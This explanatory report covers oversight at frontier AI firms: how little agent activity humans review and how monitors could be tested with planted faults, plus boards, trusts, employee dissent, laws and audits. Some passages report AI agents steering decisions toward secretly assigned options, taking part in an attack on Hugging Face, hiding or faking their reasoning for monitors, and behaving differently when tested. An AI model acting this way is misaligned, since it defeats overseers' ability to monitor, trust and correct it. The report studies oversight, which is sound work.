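The law also affects how Meta reviews its products. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta has had to carry out privacy reviews under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. The same feature could therefore go through different reviews for users in the European Union and the United States.

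### When AI agents do the work

The developers of the most advanced models have far more AI agent activity to review than people could read. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 working days of agent effort for each day of human work in November. Both figures appear in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them. The report estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside these companies.

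They derived this from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its agents over five months, and about 1,000 of them raised alerts that went to staff for review. That is about 0.01% of sessions if there were 10 million, or 0.001% if there were 100 million.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of sessions, so the total has to be estimated. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 sessions a week, which it says is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million a week. People review about 50 of the flagged sessions, after other software has filtered and summarised them. That is at most one session in a million (0.0001%).

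The estimate counts only dedicated safety reviews, so it leaves out other human checking, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before using it. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. The estimate may also overstate how much ordinary work OpenAI reviewed, since many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately trying to make agents misbehave.

A company can review a low percentage of sessions and still be careful. People don't need to read a million sessions in which an agent corrected spelling mistakes, and 50 reviews a week may be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the 50 worst sessions. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is reassuring about the problems employees noticed, but it can't show how many problems both they and the monitor missed.

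To find out, Pistillo and colleagues propose that a company plant known faults, such as a hidden security hole in a piece of code, throughout its agents' work and measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run tests of this kind on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate that step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo could gain business if governments adopted its proposals, which include independent checks, but planting faults would test a review system much better than measuring the percentage of sessions that people read.

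Large numbers of alerts are more dangerous when they arrive together. At 50 a week, reviewers would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain every delay. When an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot in September, a person began looking at the alert within three minutes, so most of the delay came after the review had begun.

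People still make the release decisions, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but AI agents now produce material for the tests and summarise and analyse the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole's model to argue that the people who approve decisions tend to accept what their agents propose. An AI system that prepares the summary could then have real authority over a release, even though an executive signs the approval.

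They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. That figure is worrying, but the agent's effect depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without it. The agent changed many decisions if they would have chosen it half the time anyway, but few if they would have chosen it 80% of the time.

### Comparing companies that build the same thing

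To find out whether size itself makes a company more careful, researchers would need to compare large and small companies that build similar systems. The AI Index's spending figures instead group companies by revenue, so a developer that trains its own models can be in the same group as a supermarket chain that bought a customer-service chatbot. If larger companies tend to build riskier systems, they may need to spend more to reach the same level of safety.

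Industry also matters. McKinsey found the highest maturity scores in financial services and in technology, media and telecommunications. Smith and colleagues adjusted for industry in their survey of product managers, but companies in the same industry can still use different AI systems. A bank can use AI to summarise meetings or to refuse loans, and refusing loans needs much more testing.

Stelling and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by grading the safety frameworks of 12 companies that were all developing advanced AI. Size did not predict these grades for written commitments in any simple way. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, and both are specialist developers.

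The airlines Rose studied all sold the same service, and profit seemed to matter for safety mainly at the smaller ones. This fits the idea that a large company can keep paying for safety in a bad year, although airlines of every size also had to meet government safety rules.

Studies of responsible-AI practitioners are mostly too small to show whether larger companies test more carefully. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 28 used surveys, with an average of 201 participants. Dividing 201 people by four company sizes and five types of system would leave about 10 people in each group. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia.

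Researchers could make a better comparison by recruiting meal-planner companies of different sizes, planting the same allergen errors in each company's next version, and counting how many its reviewers found before release. They would need to record revenue, headcount, users and number of releases separately. If the companies with the most releases per reviewer missed the most errors, whatever their revenue, size alone would not make a company safer, and executives could improve testing by launching less often or hiring more reviewers.

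## Can directors or employees overrule the chief executive?

A company's directors can overrule its chief executive because they appoint and can dismiss her. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so anyone who controls enough votes can replace a board that opposes them. Employees have no such rights, but they can object, leave or tell outsiders what they know. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors dismissed the chief executive and the employees helped bring him back.

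### Why OpenAI's directors lost in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, so Microsoft and other investors had no vote on its board, despite having put in billions of dollars.

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Her complaint included the disputed approvals for changes to GPT-4.

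Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the evidence in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The outside directors therefore learned much of what they knew about Altman from two executives who worked under him.

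Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Investors also pressed for his return, and many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors agreed within five days to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

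If nine-tenths of the staff had left, the directors would have kept formal control of a company that could no longer do much. The directors made these departures more likely by not explaining their decision, which left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Publishing the evidence might have persuaded some employees, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to support Altman.

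### Did the board act over safety?

A law firm hired by OpenAI reviewed the dismissal. The company's new board reported in March 2024 that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Murati, who had complained about Altman's contradictory statements, has also said that safety was not her main concern.

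These statements are evidence against the popular story that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. The dispute still mattered for safety, because directors don't watch the tests themselves, so they depend on executives for accurate reports.

Witnesses at the 2026 trial made several of these complaints under oath. Axios reports that Musk's lawyers also raised possible conflicts of interest, highlighting OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Directors need to know about such stakes to judge a chief executive's advice, whether or not he has done anything wrong.

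Altman testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If he is right, the directors of an AI company will always depend on people who can withhold money, even if those people have no vote. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits.

### OpenAI's safety committee

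Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

One condition concerns the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which can require stronger safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. Another requires the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

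This gives the committee far more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. However, the two boards were not very independent of each other when the new structure took effect. Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Kolter could attend its meetings and see its information, but could not vote.

The committee depends on what OpenAI's staff report to it, as the directors did in 2023, though it could question testers without their managers present or hire its own experts.

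Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't reveal what part the committee played. If a committee never blocks a release, it may be weak, or executives may be fixing problems beforehand because they expect it to object. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it changed.

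The conditions may not last either. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic has a different arrangement, which it kept when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue a stated public mission alongside shareholders' profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how Anthropic added a trust. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect some of the directors.

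The trust has five trustees, who Anthropic says have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors. The seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. They decide by majority how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two of the other five to vote with them.

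The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the trust elects four of the seven directors. That sounds like control, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* gives an important qualification:

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
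| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, and the trust can't remove the seventh director without that committee's consent. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, so it would have to act through the directors. If the founders' three directors supported him and the trust's three wanted him out, the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted, would decide.

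The trust has used its right to appoint directors. Its chair said in an Anthropic statement that it had appointed Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. It later appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board on 14 April 2026.

The trust's appointees lost their majority when Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026). That left three trust appointees on a board of six, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust lacked the majority it had a formal right to, including during the summer of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own security breaches.

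According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, before going ahead with a model, executives also had to share their decision and the main evidence with the board and the trust. The board has its own safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, at the time of KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to show its products are safe before selling them, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher.

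### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. The company had not published the agreement that governs the trust. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

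After reading the filing for the listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic has a separate class of shares for employees, which lets them vote on a limited range of matters. If he is right, a repeat of the events at OpenAI could go even worse for the overseers, because employees who wanted their chief executive back could vote as well as threaten to leave.

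The structure does protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want a faster release. The company has warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

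Anthropic also faces financial pressure, whoever elects its directors. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, although revenue was growing quickly. Anthropic has enough cash for the $70 billion due within a year, so it can afford a delay of a few months, but a much longer pause would be harder.

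### Founders at Meta and Alphabet

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. Some shares carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025 with a much smaller share of the company's value. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. If he opposed a proposal that every other shareholder supported, it would get about 39% of the vote and fail.

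The same arithmetic limits shareholders who worry about safety. Zuckerberg could ignore activists who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but he could not ignore legal claims over the issue. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted the activists for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns.

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta has at least one formal limit. The company's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent board committee on privacy. The committee receives regular briefings on Meta's privacy programme, and only a supermajority can remove its members. The settlement didn't create an equivalent committee for AI safety.

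Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes at Alphabet in 2025, so together they could replace the board and have the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dismissed. This is a stronger check on the chief executive than Meta has, but it helps safety only if the founders want more caution than Pichai does. At both companies, management gives directors reports on major risks and directors can ask for more, but neither board has publicly blocked the release of an AI model.

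Founder control can also protect safety work. A founder with a majority of the votes can accept a bad quarter to finish a test without worrying that other shareholders will remove him. But nobody inside the company can force him to run the test.

### What the law expects of directors

Directors can be sued for failing to oversee their company. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated, this duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company's illegal payments to doctors.

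Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about serious risks, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness or poor judgment is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim can get past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

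In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had not regularly discussed it. According to the court's account of the claim, directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

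Neither case went to trial, and courts dismiss most claims of this kind. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they usually have to show first that the directors are too compromised to decide whether to sue. They also need specific evidence of bad faith, which they usually look for in board minutes, before they can question witnesses. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its product hurt.

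Safety is probably as central to a company whose main product is an AI model as it was to Blue Bell, so a board that never asked for test results would be taking a legal risk. But a board that received regular reports and approved a release that later did harm would have a good defence, even if its decision was poor. The law therefore gives directors a much stronger reason to ask about tests than to overrule the chief executive.

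Directors can also breach their duty of oversight by ignoring warnings, but this is hard to prove if the warnings never reach the board. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees emailed executives to complain about poor monitoring. A Delaware court held in 2023 that executives owe a duty of oversight too, but shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

Shareholders, but not customers harmed by the product, could also sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the mission. At a listed company, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can bring such a claim. Legal experts told Boston 25 News that a claim against Anthropic would be difficult to prove because the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

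### Would an ethics board help?

Researchers have proposed that AI companies set up ethics boards, expert groups that would advise directors and monitor how the company handles ethical risks. Directors often work part-time and serve on several boards, so they may lack the time or expertise to question a technical report. An ethics board could review individual releases, interpret the company's principles in difficult cases, or elect directors, as Anthropic's trust does.

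An oversight body's power would depend on its design. An internal committee sees more of the company's work but depends on the executives it judges. An external body with a contract can make binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, but it does not decide when Meta releases an AI model.

Two earlier advisory boards ended badly. In 2019, Google closed an outside council on AI about a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had had an ethics board for three years when it announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

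The members of Axon's ethics board could do little except resign, because the company was free to announce a product without asking them. An ethics board would need the right to see test results before the company commits to a launch, and enough staff to examine them. If its advice isn't binding, the board would also need permission to publish that advice, so that a chief executive who rejected it would have to explain why.

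### When employees refuse

Project Maven is still the clearest case of employees changing an executive decision about AI. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to withdraw the company from the US defence project. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI principles, which included a commitment not to build weapons.

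About 4,000 employees signed, less than 5% of Alphabet's staff at the time. They had three advantages: their demand was easy to understand and check, Google needed engineers with their skills, and management had valued the contract at only $9 million. Stopping a major product release would cost far more, so executives would have much more reason to resist.

Their success was also temporary, because Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025. By then the company had become less tolerant of protest. It dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, but employees considering a protest will have noticed the dismissals.

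The requests in open letters about AI safety are less definite, so it is harder to know whether the letters work. In a June 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them, provide an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public when other routes fail.

In July 2026, another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the speed of development. Amodei published an essay with almost the same title in September, and Altman agreed with its main point. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and the wish to avoid stricter laws. Agreeing that the industry should slow down also doesn't commit a chief executive to delaying any particular model. Employees could more easily check whether they had influenced a decision if they asked for something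 specific, such as a minimum number of weeks for outside testing.

Resigning is a stronger signal of concern because employees give up their jobs, but it removes a critic from the company. The most consequential resignations so far are probably those of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020 partly over differences about safety. They gained the authority to run a company their own way, but they also created a powerful competitor to OpenAI, which may have increased the pressure on both companies to release models quickly.

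### What the law protects

Employees who report a danger may lose their jobs, so legal protection affects how much directors and the public find out. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, whether to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter, so the board doesn't have to rely only on the chief executive's summary.

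The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A catastrophic danger means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A tester who finds that a meal planner recommends peanuts to people with allergies can't use this protection. Other California laws could protect her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, but much unsafe behaviour by AI systems is not clearly illegal.

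Anthropic's listing brings its employees under another law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Suppose a company tells investors that it completes its safety tests before releasing any model, and an employee knows that executives skipped one. She could report the false statement as possible fraud, even if the model has not hurt anyone. Talking to a journalist is riskier, because these laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or within the company.

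A law also can't easily protect someone when the reason for her dismissal is disputed, as with the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. A court might eventually decide who was right, but the company would probably have released the product at issue long before then.

### The employees who doubt the next models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

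Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the specific claim that they would put profits first.

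Two dozen people are too few to show what most employees at two large companies think, and because they are anonymous, we can't tell how many of them had seen the tests. But at least one senior employee has raised the worry publicly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

Employees who speak out may also be acting against their own financial interests. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price of $83 for the first time on the morning the article appeared, though the article may not have caused the fall. Someone with 50,000 shares would lose $415,000 if the price fell 10% from $83, and most employees could not yet sell more than a small part of their holdings.

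Some insiders suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This would avoid exposing the public directly, but it would also weaken the directors' control. OpenAI's safety committee has a clear power to halt a release, but that power wouldn't apply to a model the company never releases. To oversee internal models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, directors would need to approve the start of a large training run or the first use of a model by staff. Employees would also need a way to reach the directors before either decision.

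Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said in response to the article that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. If they testified, they could say which models had failed which tests and whether anyone had told the directors.

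## Can auditors, regulators and courts hold executives to their principles?

Executives who overrule their safety staff may still have to answer to people outside the company. Regulators can demand documents and seek fines, courts can make a company pay for harm, and auditors can examine its tests. As of December 2026, though, most of these outsiders can check only whether a company followed a policy its own executives wrote.

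| Check | What outsiders can see | What they can order | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company documents and the model itself | Safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal, backed by fines | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Fines, through the courts | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 |
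| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Fines, through the courts | Large developers of advanced models | January 2027 |
| US consumer law | Internal documents, on legal demand | An end to the deception, and sometimes payments | Nearly all companies | Already in force |
| White House accord | Whatever each company shows its auditor | Nothing | The six companies that signed | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
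| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | As much as an employee, if the companies keep their promise | Nothing | Those two companies | Promised in September 2026 |

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document these models and give information to the businesses that build on them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) finds that the EU places more responsibility on developers than the United States, Singapore, Japan or Canada does.

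The Act adds duties for developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including through red-teaming, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, which is large enough to matter when executives decide on a launch date.

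The Act doesn't set a pass mark, however, or require a field test with ordinary users. It also largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and one such model was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them.

### American laws that rely on companies' own policies

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down.

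SB 53 doesn't specify how long a test must last or which result should stop a release. A one-week test complies if the company's framework allows it. OpenAI's chief executive could release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking the law, because the company's framework lets him. Executives can also weaken a framework, as long as the company publishes the new version and explains the change.

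The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that loses $50 million with each week of delay, as in the earlier example, would lose that much in about three and a half hours of delay.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. CalMatters reports that the threshold is high and that the law covers incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but an attack that hurts nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, could still go unreported.

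New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law that requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test its policy required. But if auditors compare a company's conduct only with its own policy, a company with a weak policy could pass every year.

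In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to produce auditors the public can trust. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state must publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. State experts later proposed making outside testing compulsory, which implies that developers can still decline it.

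Of these laws, therefore, only the EU's directly requires developers to test their most capable models. The American laws mainly require a company to publish a policy and keep to it. Rost describes a much stronger system for medical devices. In the United States, the maker of an AI device that reads X-rays needs permission before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration can later withdraw that permission.

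The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

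### When a broken promise counts as deception

These safety laws deal with extreme dangers, so most of them don't cover a faulty meal planner. Consumer law also covers ordinary products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for making a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and it doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

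A statement such as "we value safety" is usually too vague to prove false. But suppose the meal planner's website says that people with food allergies test every version before release, and executives skipped that test for the latest one. That claim is specific and false, and a customer with an allergy may well have relied on it. The FTC would have a good case even if nobody had fallen ill.

Many AI ethics principles fall in between. Google's pledge not to build weapons was specific, but a regulator would struggle to show that it affected anyone's decision to use Google's search engine. Google also withdrew the pledge publicly, and companies can generally change their policies for the future if they do so openly.

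The FTC usually settles a company's first deception case with an order, and large penalties follow if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated its 2012 privacy agreement with the FTC. The company had made the original promises before 2012, so executives who broke them might have left long before it paid.

SB 53 more directly prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, even if no consumer relied on those statements.

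All of these rules give cautious lawyers a reason to advise executives to promise less, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A legal duty to publish a framework reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses the wording.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation is not an accusation and may not lead to a case.

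The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead a federal task force on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump created the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. Ferguson may therefore have to decide whether the inquiry should lead to a case that could slow down companies he is supposed to help stay ahead.

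### What courts can uncover

Lawsuits have probably revealed more about executives' decisions than any published framework. A court can compel a company to hand over information it would not volunteer, as the cases against OpenAI and Meta showed.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If he wins, developers can expect to pay for more of the harm they cause others, which would give them more reason to test carefully.

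However, a lawsuit normally comes after the harm. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, warned that courts could take from a few years to more than a decade to settle who is liable for damage caused by AI, and wanted lawmakers to settle it sooner. SB 1047 would have done so only for disasters, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

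### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

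Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories have since agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

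The external auditor is potentially the most useful of these measures, but the accord gives companies a lot of control over the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Each company also decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they do it.

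The board committee will probably matter most at companies that don't have an AI safety committee, such as Meta. It could give Meta's directors test results they would not otherwise see, though Mark Zuckerberg would still control their election.

The accord could have legal effects that its signatories didn't intend. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its models when none has, it could face a claim for deception.

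### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Earlier in September, Dario Amodei had made a more specific promise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This access would let outsiders watch a model during training, when changes are easier to make than just before a launch.

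In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment gives an early indication of how much outsiders may see. METR found that AI was probably helping the company improve its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but report that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped partway through. A similar check at OpenAI could have settled the argument over whether it kept its 20% promise. Readers can't judge the assessment's conclusions without the evidence behind them, though Anthropic may have had good security reasons for some of the limits.

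An evaluator may also hesitate to upset the company that gives it access. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that reading a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Even an evaluator with an employee's access could therefore approve a model that behaves well only during tests.

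### Could the whole industry slow down?

Amodei made his promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers were improving their models too quickly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter on the same subject.

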